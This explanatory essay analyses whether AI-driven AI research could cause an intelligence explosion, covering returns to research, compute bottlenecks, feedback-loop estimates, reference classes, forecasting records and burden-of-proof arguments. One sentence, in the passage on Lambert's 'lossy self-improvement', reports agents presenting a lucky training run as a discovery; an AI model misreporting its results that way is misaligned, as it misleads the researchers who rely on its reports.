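This is the general growth equation with *b* equal to λ − β. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so doubling times shrink when λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that *r* is above 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. It crosses 1 at the same point, but its values are otherwise different.)

The table compares two cases in which the first doubling takes six months, roughly the recent pace of software progress by Forethought's estimate.

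| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, *r* | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Improvement after two years | 23-fold | 12-fold |
| Improvement after five years | 65,000-fold | 220-fold |
| Long run | infinite after about 7.5 years | keeps growing, ever more slowly |

After two years, the cases differ by less than a factor of two, even though one is heading for infinity and the other is slowing down.

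The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, but not how fast it starts. A company that can train an AI researcher also has enough computers to run a huge number of copies. Forethought's rough guess is that this extra labour could cut the first doubling to a month or two. At one month, the left-hand column would reach infinity in 15 months instead of 7.5 years. Even if progress were slowing, it could still be fast for a while. With *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, Forethought calculates that software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

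Two loops with the same *r* can also accelerate at different rates. When *r* is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the previous one if λ is 1, but 76% as long if λ is 0.6. Forethought's examples use the 63% figure because they leave out duplicated work.

The equation also puts no ceiling on software quality, and it has no terms for training data, the computing power that experiments use, or the months a new model spends in training. Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of a fixed set of computers, but they see no reason for those limits to lie just above the first AI that can do all of AI research. Companies will probably train such an AI with far more computation than a human brain uses as a person grows up, which suggests there is room for improvement.

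### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work, by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of people working on it. Epoch AI has done this for several fields, and Forethought collects the central estimates:

| Field | *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
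| Solving logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Forethought considers computer vision the most relevant of these, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate measures how efficiently a system can be trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently the system runs once trained.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for improvements the data leave out. Better prompting, fine-tuning and faster "thinking" multiply the gains from better training and might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities, as well as old ones achieved with less compute, might double it again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the data come from years when researchers had growing computing power, which a software-only loop would lack.

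At the bottom of that range, ignoring duplicated work, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 70% as long. The range includes both a loop that quickly slows and one that accelerates sharply. The adjustments are mostly judgement, and they change the estimate more than most of the differences between fields do.

The underlying measurements are weak too. Some estimates use the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Modern language models depend on residual connections, a technique from computer vision, so counting only language papers leaves out some of the work behind them, but counting every vision paper would include a great deal of irrelevant work. Staff numbers at AI companies leave out the academics whose ideas the companies use. If research has grown more slowly outside the companies than inside them, estimates of *r* based on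 staff numbers are too low.

Measures of software quality are no better. For language models, researchers mostly have an average rate of improvement over several years, so they have to assume that progress was steady. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of that average ranging from a threefold improvement per year, for the main stage of training alone, to tenfold, for all software improvements together. If research effort triples each year, the first figure gives an *r* of 1 and the second an *r* of 2.1.

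Even a perfect estimate would have to be extrapolated far beyond the conditions the equation was designed for. Economists designed it for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, whereas automation could multiply research a thousandfold within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how much progress enough researchers could make in five minutes, although a single experiment can take weeks.

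### Can AI researchers replace computing power?

AI research uses a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into the final training of its models, and 90% into experiments. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no additional computers, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

How serious this would be depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for research effort, *R*, when labour *L* and computing power *K* matter equally at the start, is:

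R = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

The next table shows how much research effort rises if labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500 | 500,000 | none |

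If computing power stays fixed, any elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, which rules out growth to infinity. At an elasticity of 0.5, even a million times as many researchers would not double research effort. But at 0.9 the ceiling is about 500 times the starting level, which allows a very large acceleration first.

An elasticity of 1 also weakens the loop. The standard model assumes that a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by 1%. If the actual increase is *q*%, the loop accelerates only if *r* × *q* is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, which puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If computing power accounts for the other two-thirds, *q* is about one-third, and *r* would have to exceed 3. Most of Forethought's range for *r*, which was 1 to 4 before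 its reduction for fixed hardware, is below 3.

Economists have tried to measure the elasticity by studying how AI companies changed their mix of staff and computers as relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the models they are meant to improve.

If small experiments are good enough, better software eases the shortage of computing power, because each experiment needs less of it and the same computers can run more. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them and stop them once the answer is clear. But if researchers have to test ideas at full size, a fixed set of computers can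 run only a fixed number of tests, however good the software becomes.

There is some evidence that algorithms improve faster at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study which found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Some of the best ideas may therefore look unimpressive in a small-scale test. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training, and the company must buy more to go further. But companies expected to keep buying computers, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale, and they would look for different ones if their hardware were fixed.

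Hardware will probably not stay fixed. The world's stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months, and better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' full model, the strength of the software loop adds to the strength of the loops that run through money, so a software loop with a strength of 0.6 would need only another 0.4 from the other loops to reach the threshold of 1. The researchers expect the loops through the wider economy to be slower, but they have little data on how strong those loops are.

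### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the software loop by breaking it into three parts:

loop strength = *r* × (gain in research effort per capability point) × (capability points per unit of software progress)

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and set *r* to 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that a 1% improvement in software adds about 0.065 points to the index, so gaining one point takes about a 15% improvement. To sustain an acceleration, that extra point must raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet this threshold.

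Nobody has directly measured how much AI's benefit to engineering increases with each point of model capability. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. Cunningham and colleagues combine that difference with the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported for a different model, Mythos Preview, which gives about 9% per point. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback loop has been too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself.

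Small changes in the assumptions can reverse that conclusion:

| Assumption | *r* | Gain per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' calculation | 1 | 9% | 0.6 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 1 | 17% | 1.1 |
| Software improves tenfold a year, not threefold | 2.1 | 9% | 1.2 |
| Research became 1.5 times as productive, not four times | 1 | 2.5% | 0.2 |

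The second row matters because 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from barely helping to helping a lot. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. The third row may overstate *r*, because research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold, and *r* is lower if effort grows faster for the same progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

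In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors called the calibration very loose and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam uses the same model but finds a much larger shortfall: the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the other values stay the same, AI raised research productivity only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over those 16 points. This lower range is plausible because self-reports like the fourfold figure are unreliable, but it requires that most of the gain engineers report does not carry through to the finished model.

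A loop above the threshold might not stay there. Once AI has made some steps of training much more efficient, the steps it can't improve limit the overall rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and think spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others. Improving data could have a similar effect, since filtering out bad training text helps only once, though AI may be able to keep designing new practice tasks for its successors.

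In *Where I stand on RSI*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that thousands of AI agents are doing fairly productive work at the leading companies. Lambert expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which AI helps build better AI but some of the gain is lost in each cycle. These losses include the time people spend reviewing AI-written code and the false leads that follow when an agent presents a lucky training run as a discovery.

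In the model, losses like these reduce *q* but don't necessarily stop the acceleration. A loop with an *r* of 2 that loses 30% of the gain each time still has a strength of 1.4. The losses rule out an explosion only if they are large enough to cancel the surplus or if they grow as the systems become more complicated. Such growth seems quite likely for large software projects, but nobody has measured it for AI research.

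Lambert also thinks the competitive culture of AI companies in San Francisco amplifies fear, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not appear when predicted. These are reasons to discount the mood inside the companies, but they have little bearing on the value of *r*.

### How short a generation can get

The standard equation assumes that each improvement immediately helps with the next one, so it ignores Ord's generation time.

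A quantity *x* that starts at 1 and grows according to dx/dt = x² reaches infinity after one unit of time. If *x* instead increases by x² once per unit of time, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This is faster than any exponential, but the value is finite at every date.

Growth can reach infinity by a particular date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it. They fit if the generations last 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year and so on, which add up to two years, and then even adding 1 to *x* each time is enough. If they last 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so *x* never becomes infinite by any date, however large each improvement is. Ord proves that, in general, the curve becomes vertical only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one.

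Forethought expected training time to delay an explosion but not prevent one. If software makes training 30 times as efficient, a company can use part of the gain to train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. If companies do something similar with each generation, training time keeps shrinking towards zero.

Ord doubts that AI research could keep accelerating itself indefinitely. An AI agent can rewrite the code around its model in seconds, but that changes only a small part of the system. Designing a better main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Each of these steps could become much faster, but probably has some minimum time.

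Ord thinks that if generations have a minimum length, an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would start as an exponential at human speed, then accelerate as AI takes over the research and the generations get shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, which would eventually level off.

The delay may matter little early in a takeoff. In the example with *r* at 1.2, the doubling time falls from six months to three after ten doublings, or about 3.7 years. If a generation can't take less than three months, the standard equation becomes increasingly unreliable from about that point, and the date at which it reaches infinity is meaningless. But by then the software would already be about 1,000 times better. Growth would have been slightly slower than the equation implies, because the delay has some effect from the start.

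### What better data could settle

Forethought, Naam, and Cunningham and colleagues agree that the loop has a threshold and roughly agree on how to calculate it. They disagree about the numbers, chiefly *r* and how much a better model adds to research effort. AI companies could narrow these disagreements by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and AI labour, and how many of their technical advances came from AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers.

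Ord disagrees with the standard model's equation itself, and much of the dispute about computing power is also about the equation. Elasticities of 0.9 and 1 give nearly the same result when labour grows tenfold, but very different results when it grows a millionfold. Ord argues that measurements over any finite period can neither confirm nor rule out growth to infinity, because a loop that is weak now could strengthen later, or a strong one could weaken. They are more useful for estimating how long the next thousandfold improvement will take, which is mostly what people preparing for takeoff need to know.

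Researchers also disagree about what *A* should measure. The standard equation describes a growing number of copies of an AI researcher, not a smarter one. Ord calls this a labour explosion and points out that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. He treats the standard result as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that AI becomes superhuman at improving training software, where a computer can score every attempt, but improves less at work that is harder to check. The software loop could then accelerate while the effects on the rest of the economy lagged.

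Experiments could test some of these assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company randomly give its research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI agents. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the two are poor substitutes for each other. A survey can only cover conditions that managers know something about, but with AI agents, a company could give one team 100 times the usual labour on the same computers and see whether it kept making progress.

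## Which past systems AI should be compared with

Models of the AI research loop produce different forecasts because nobody has measured some of their inputs. Another way to forecast is to look at how earlier self-reinforcing systems turned out.

| System | What fed back | Form of growth | What limited it | How far it got | What the loop improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | people had children and ideas | faster than exponential until the 1960s | parents chose smaller families | about 11 doublings since 10,000 BCE | tools and knowledge, not brains |
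| World output | output supported more inventors | sped up, smoothly or in jumps, until about 1970 | extra income stopped producing extra people | still growing about 3% a year | tools and knowledge, not brains |
| Computer chips | design software and revenue | exponential | heat, for clock speed | 12 doublings in clock speed, 27 in transistors per product | design software, not engineers |
| Science | findings and instruments | exponential in papers, disputed in importance | harder discoveries, longer training | papers grew almost a millionfold in 300 years | instruments, not brains |
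| AlphaGo Zero | games against itself | fast, then slowing | a fixed learning algorithm | far beyond the best human players | the player, not the learning algorithm |
| Agents that edit their own code | better agents made the edits | fast, then slowing | a frozen language model | level with the best human-designed open-source agent | the code around the model, not the model |
| Nuclear fission | neutrons | exponential above the threshold | fuel or control rods | billions of watts in power reactors | nothing |
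| AI research | models help to build models | pace at Anthropic about doubled since October 2025 | unknown | unknown | software and, increasingly, the models themselves |

In every past case, at least one measure of progress levelled off or became harder to raise, but the causes differed. A part that the loop couldn't improve held back chips, science and both kinds of program. Population growth slowed because parents chose to have fewer children, and the Chicago pile stopped because its operators shut it down.

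Bottlenecks are the mechanism that AI most plausibly shares with past systems, because AI research also depends on experiments, chip supply and training time. But we can't infer from bottlenecks how early the slowdown comes. Of the past systems, only the two kinds of program can be compared directly with human ability, and only AlphaGo Zero went far beyond it.

The last column contains the main argument for treating AI as different. People did the inventing in the first four systems, but AI increasingly does the inventing in AI research.

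### The reference class problem

Anyone who wants a base rate has to decide which of these rows to count and whether to add others. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The householder's next kitchen could be compared with the builder's past kitchens, past jobs involving a gas pipe or past January jobs, and the rate of overruns may differ for each.

Many philosophers had treated the reference class problem as a difficulty only for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects the other main accounts of probability, including those based on degrees of belief, if probabilities are meant to guide decisions. In his view, probabilities are always relative to some class or condition. If so, "the probability of an intelligence explosion" is incomplete until the speaker specifies that class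 or condition, and the speaker still has to decide which one to rely on.

The narrowest class that fits AI research can't provide a base rate. If the class is defined in enough detail, AI research is its only member, and the outcome of that research isn't known yet.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that the problem is more manageable for someone making many predictions at once, such as a lender assessing thousands of applicants. They accept that the same tools cannot solve it for an individual case, so statistics helps less with AI takeoff, which is an individual case.

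To see how much the choice matters, we need a way to turn a short record into a probability. Laplace's *rule of succession* does this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

probability of success next time = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

If five comparable loops produced no explosion, the rule gives 1/7, or 14%. If 20 produced none, it gives 1/22, or about 5%.

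| Reference class | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops in general | no explosion in, say, 20 | 5% |
| Population, output, chips, science and self-improving programs | no explosion in 5 | 14% |
| Technologies | large, robust jumps in about 0.1% of years | 1% per decade |
| Transitions to a new mode of economic growth | much faster growth in 2 out of 2 | 75% |
| Changes in who does the thinking | humans outpaced other animals, 1 out of 1 | 67% |

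These estimates range from 1% to 75%, and they don't all measure the same thing. The figure for technologies concerns a single leap. The figure for growth transitions assumes that AI will start a new mode of growth, which is much of what people dispute.

Even the zero counts are debatable. Hanson estimates that world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era. At 3% growth a year, it now doubles in less than 25 years. A year of growth today equals almost 40 years of growth then, an acceleration that would count as an explosion under GovAI's definition. Counting it changes the second row from 0 in 5 to 1 in 5 and raises the estimate from 14% to 29%.

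Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on forecasting how a film will do when its director has made several others. A forecaster could compare it with the director's other films or with other films in the genre. Kahneman suggested looking at more than one reference class and thinking harder if they give different forecasts. For AI, the forecasts differ so much that an average would mean little, so people have to argue about which similarities matter.

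### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what carries over

This question took up much of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson first compared AI with sets of tools that help improve one another. Such sets sometimes improve in a rapid burst, but the bursts usually end quickly, and Hanson counted at most three in human history that substantially changed world growth. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that a company could improve its own tools in private until it was able to take over most industries.

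Hanson also compared AI with the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Like his series of growth modes, these transitions suggested that another jump to much faster growth might be due. He could therefore take very fast growth seriously and still doubt that one project would cause it. He gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky gave it over 10%.

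Yudkowsky replied that the right way to forecast depends on the problem. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understood each part precisely. For a project that resembles many earlier ones, such as remodeling a kitchen, the record of those projects usually predicts the outcome better than a detailed plan does. But when the underlying causes change, people who rely on the record end up arguing about which cases are similar. He thought the best anyone could do then was to reason about the causes and draw loose conclusions about direction.

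His example was Moore's law. Human engineers produced the trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, he would expect chips to improve faster than the past trend, though he didn't claim to know how much faster.

Hanson objected to this contrast between surface patterns and deep causes, arguing that every method of reasoning ignores some details and that which details matter depends on the question. For example, a hammer's weight matters to someone deciding whether to carry it, but someone holding it in a thunderstorm needs to know that it conducts electricity. He preferred concepts from growth economics because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades on many kinds of innovation.

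Yudkowsky asked whether brains, farming and industry had anything in common besides a sudden speedup in growth. If Hanson's series of growth transitions includes a change only when growth speeds up, it can't show how often similar changes fail to speed up growth. Hanson himself gave the series a 25% to 50% chance of not continuing roughly as before.

Later in the Overcoming Bias debate, Hanson said that almost anything can look new or familiar, depending on which features one emphasises. Yudkowsky answered that a description too coarse to include the new feedback loop can't show that the loop makes no difference. That seems right, but including the loop doesn't show how strong it is. Recent models combine the two approaches by putting Yudkowsky's loop into an equation from growth economics.

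Neither approach predicted how AI would develop. Hanson expected computer copies of human brains to come first, and Yudkowsky expected hand-coded AI. Companies instead built today's leading systems by training them on huge amounts of data.

### Evolution as a precedent

Yudkowsky's most extreme example of a break with the past was the first molecule that copied itself. Before life, stars formed and burned, but a star that lasted longer didn't pass on that advantage. An observer who had watched only stars for billions of years would have had no precedent for animals.

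The example shows that a long record can be a poor guide to the future when a new kind of process begins. It doesn't provide a base rate, because we don't know how many planets had similar chemistry and never produced life. Our evidence is also biased towards success, because everyone who can discuss the question lives on a planet where life did begin.

The evolution of human brains is a closer comparison. Animals had brains for hundreds of millions of years before the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, roughly six or seven million years ago. Natural selection worked the same way after the split, yet in that much shorter time it produced a species that builds rockets. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that brains had not become much harder to improve by the time they reached a chimpanzee's level.

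One reader answered that conditions may have favoured intelligence only briefly. Only species as intelligent as ours ask about their own history, so we would find a rapid rise in our past even if such rises are very rare. Another reader replied that this kind of luck should have sped up every stage of evolution leading to us, including the steps before animals had brains, so it wouldn't explain a burst at the end. That reply would be stronger if we knew that the last step was at least as likely as the others.

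Readers also pointed out that brains influenced their own evolution through people's choice of partners. This feedback loop was weak, because people chose partners for many reasons besides intelligence and couldn't redesign their children's brains. Brain evolution is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to improve intelligence than about what happens when intelligence improves itself.

### Everyday loops and missing cases

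In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman drew on much more ordinary precedents. Teachers train other teachers, but schools don't get better at an ever-increasing rate. Companies spend profits on research that raises profits, but none has taken over the world. Larger populations produce more useful mutations, which can help them grow further. Smartphone sales rose quickly until most people who wanted a phone had one, and an invasive species spreads until it runs out of territory.

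Newman also gave an example of a loop that is too weak. A company spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for research that makes production 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover the money or fund a second project of the same size, even without interest.

Most of the loops on Newman's list have obviously low returns, so they are weak evidence about AI. Adding 50 more like them would push the rule of succession's estimate below 2% but would provide no information about loops with high returns.

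Newman suggested several signs to watch for. One was AI moving beyond routine coding to work such as improving training algorithms, which has since begun to happen. He considered this necessary for takeoff but not sufficient. He also said that progress sustained only by exponentially growing investment would count against takeoff, an argument Naam makes today.

A list of loops can also be unrepresentative. Suppose people start 1,000 loops, of which 900 fizzle out unnoticed, 90 grow a lot before levelling off and ten explode. A historian who knows only about the 100 that grew would find that 10% exploded, although the rate for all loops is 1%. For AI, 10% may be the better figure, because AI research has already grown far past the stage at which most loops fizzle out.

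A list of past self-reinforcing systems can also omit runaway cases, because nobody would be left to record one that killed everyone. Newman argued that no recursive process has ever spiralled completely out of control, because the Earth still exists in its current form. But we would observe a surviving Earth whether such disasters were common or rare. The Earth is also a poor example of stability when the process transforms a planet without leaving it lifeless, since self-copying molecules led to the life that now covers it.

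### From a base rate to a forecast

A base rate is only a starting point, to be revised as evidence comes in. Suppose someone begins with a 10% chance that AI research will explode, or odds of 1 to 9. They then find evidence that is five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The odds become 5 to 9, and the probability rises to about 36%.

The same evidence would raise a prior of 1/22 to 19% and a prior of 1/7 to 45%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the original 10% prior to 74%. However, independent evidence about AI is hard to find. The time horizon and Anthropic's index, for example, both measure how well models do on well-specified tasks, so a forecaster who counts them as separate evidence will adjust their estimate too much.

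The most reliable finding about past self-reinforcing systems is that their growth eventually ends. Both sides of the AI takeoff debate expect this, so the finding has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds of a takeoff.

Being certain of a limit says little about timing either, as the figures for logistic growth show:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, relative to the start | Further growth possible |
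|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,000-fold |
| 1% | 99% | 100-fold |
| 10% | 90% | 10-fold |
| 50% | 50% | 2-fold |
| 90% | 10% | 1.1-fold |

A system at a tenth of its ceiling has lost only a tenth of its growth rate. If AI as good as the best human researchers were at that point, it would still be improving at almost its full rate and could become about ten times better. If it were at half the ceiling, its growth would already be much slower. The important question is therefore how far the ceiling is above human ability, and most past systems provide no evidence about that.

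### Semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most careful attempt to forecast AI from reference classes, but it estimates when someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), not how takeoff would unfold. It defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and each year learned only how much effort had gone into the field and whether it had produced AGI.

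After 64 years without AGI, the rule of succession gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower starting probability, 1/*N*. In the simplest version, after *n* years of failure the chance of success in the next year is:

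1 / (N + n)

With *N* at 300, the yearly chance of AGI falls only from 1/300 to 1/364 after 64 years without success, because a starting chance that low already made decades of failure likely. The chance of AGI by 2036 then comes to about 4%.

To choose *N*, Davidson compared four reference classes:

| Reference class | Suggested chance in the first year | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
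| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 to 1/50 | most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

Of Davidson's four reference classes, conjectures had the best data, but he doubted that proving a conjecture resembles building AGI. The most relevant class had worse data. Its 11 examples took a median of 75 years. All of them had succeeded, so he lowered his conservative estimate to allow for this selection.

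Davidson settled on a probability of AGI in the first year of between 1/1,000 and 1/100. Counting trials by researchers' time instead of calendar years raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting them by computing power raised it to 15%, because both inputs were growing quickly. Combining these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gave 8%. Other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

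A comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2022) called the semi-informative priors method useless because a "first trial" isn't a clear-cut event with a sensible probability. Davidson partly avoids this problem by choosing the starting probability to fit a longer period, such as a 25% chance of success in 100 years. It then makes little difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year, but someone still has to choose the 25%.

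The same method shows that, with so few cases, the estimated chance of an explosion depends more on the starting assumption than on the record. The rule of succession starts with a 50% chance that a loop explodes. If someone starts at 10% instead, five loops without an explosion lower the estimate to 1/15, and 20 lower it to 1/30. If they start at 1%, the estimates are 1/105 and 1/120.

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was to AGI and how quickly it was getting closer. That was reasonable for a prior, but his 8% shouldn't be anyone's final forecast now that AI leads part of the research at a major company. His later work with Forethought models the research loop.

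### How forecasters have done

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people call unrelated methods "the outside view" and so borrow the good reputation of reference class forecasting. His examples include extending a trend, deferring to a survey, averaging several methods, starting from an intuitive prior, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. His impression was that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and he advised people to name the method they had used.

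Critics replied that the term is still useful for distinguishing between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. Kokotajlo also noted, crediting Yudkowsky, that a reference class needs a larger sample and closer similarity than an analogy does. By that standard, population, chips and AlphaGo Zero are closer to a set of analogies than to a reference class, because they differ from one another at least as much as AI differs from any of them.

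The largest test so far of general forecasting skill on these questions is a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record on shorter-range questions) and 89 experts worked through four rounds, partly in teams. One side argued that recent AI progress was impressive, and the other replied that this argument gave too much weight to the recent past.

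The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with results up to mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
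| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in language models caused all four, so they are far from independent and the real ratio is much smaller.

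The forecasters were sometimes too optimistic about technology. For example, they expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, how well "the outside view" did in this tournament depends on which of Kokotajlo's methods the term refers to.

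More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. But company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

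These errors are a reason to distrust low forecasts of what AI will be able to do in the next few years, but they are weaker evidence about takeoff. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the median expert gave 19%. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters put the chance of such growth at 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, which is inconsistent because any growth by 2070 also counts as growth by 2100. The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so we can't tell from the results so far whose long-range forecasts to trust.

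## Who bears the burden of proof

No record of past forecasts shows whose long-range views on takeoff to trust, so people often argue about who has to prove what. They use "burden of proof" in three senses.

An *evidential burden* comes from a low prior. The less likely a claim is at the start, the stronger the evidence it needs. An *argumentative burden* comes from making an assertion, because anyone who wants others to accept a claim owes them reasons. A *practical burden* depends on how sure people must be before they act, given how bad each kind of mistake would be.

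Suppose an engineer tells a town council that its footbridge will collapse this year. About one bridge of that type in 10,000 collapses each year, so the evidential burden is heavy. The engineer produces a photograph of a crack that is ten times as common on bridges about to fail as on other bridges. This raises the chance of collapse to about 1 in 1,000, so the bridge will still almost certainly stand. But if an inspection costs £5,000 and would prevent a £20 million collapse, it is worth paying for if the chance is above 1 in 4,000. The engineer has met the practical burden of justifying an inspection, but has not come close to meeting the evidential burden of showing that the bridge will collapse.

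A councillor who replies that the bridge will stand is also making a claim and should give a reason for it. The record of similar bridges is a good reason, but it doesn't show that an inspection is unnecessary.

If the photograph turns out to show a different bridge, the chance of collapse goes back to 1 in 10,000 and no lower. Refuting an argument for a claim removes support for the claim but doesn't show that it is false.

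### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad places the burden of proof on people who expect the general intelligence of self-improving AI to grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He doesn't call this impossible, but he gives five reasons for doubting it and argues that its supporters haven't overcome them.

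Thorstad's first reason is that the claim is extraordinary, by which he means its prior is low. Growth would have to be very fast and sustained. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, and supporters usually have faster growth in mind. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months.

How much proof is needed depends on the claim. Thorstad disputes the claim that a machine will exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. GovAI defines an explosion as years of progress in months, which requires much less. Thorstad sets aside some weaker claims about AI and economic growth, which he says deserve serious consideration.

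His second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He argues that this difficulty comes from the problem itself, so replacing human researchers with machines won't remove it. He also argues that even a slow decline in returns becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

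The standard model of AI research already includes that compounding, and it still predicts that progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. Supporters therefore have to show that *r* is high enough, and the published estimates are too uncertain to show this.

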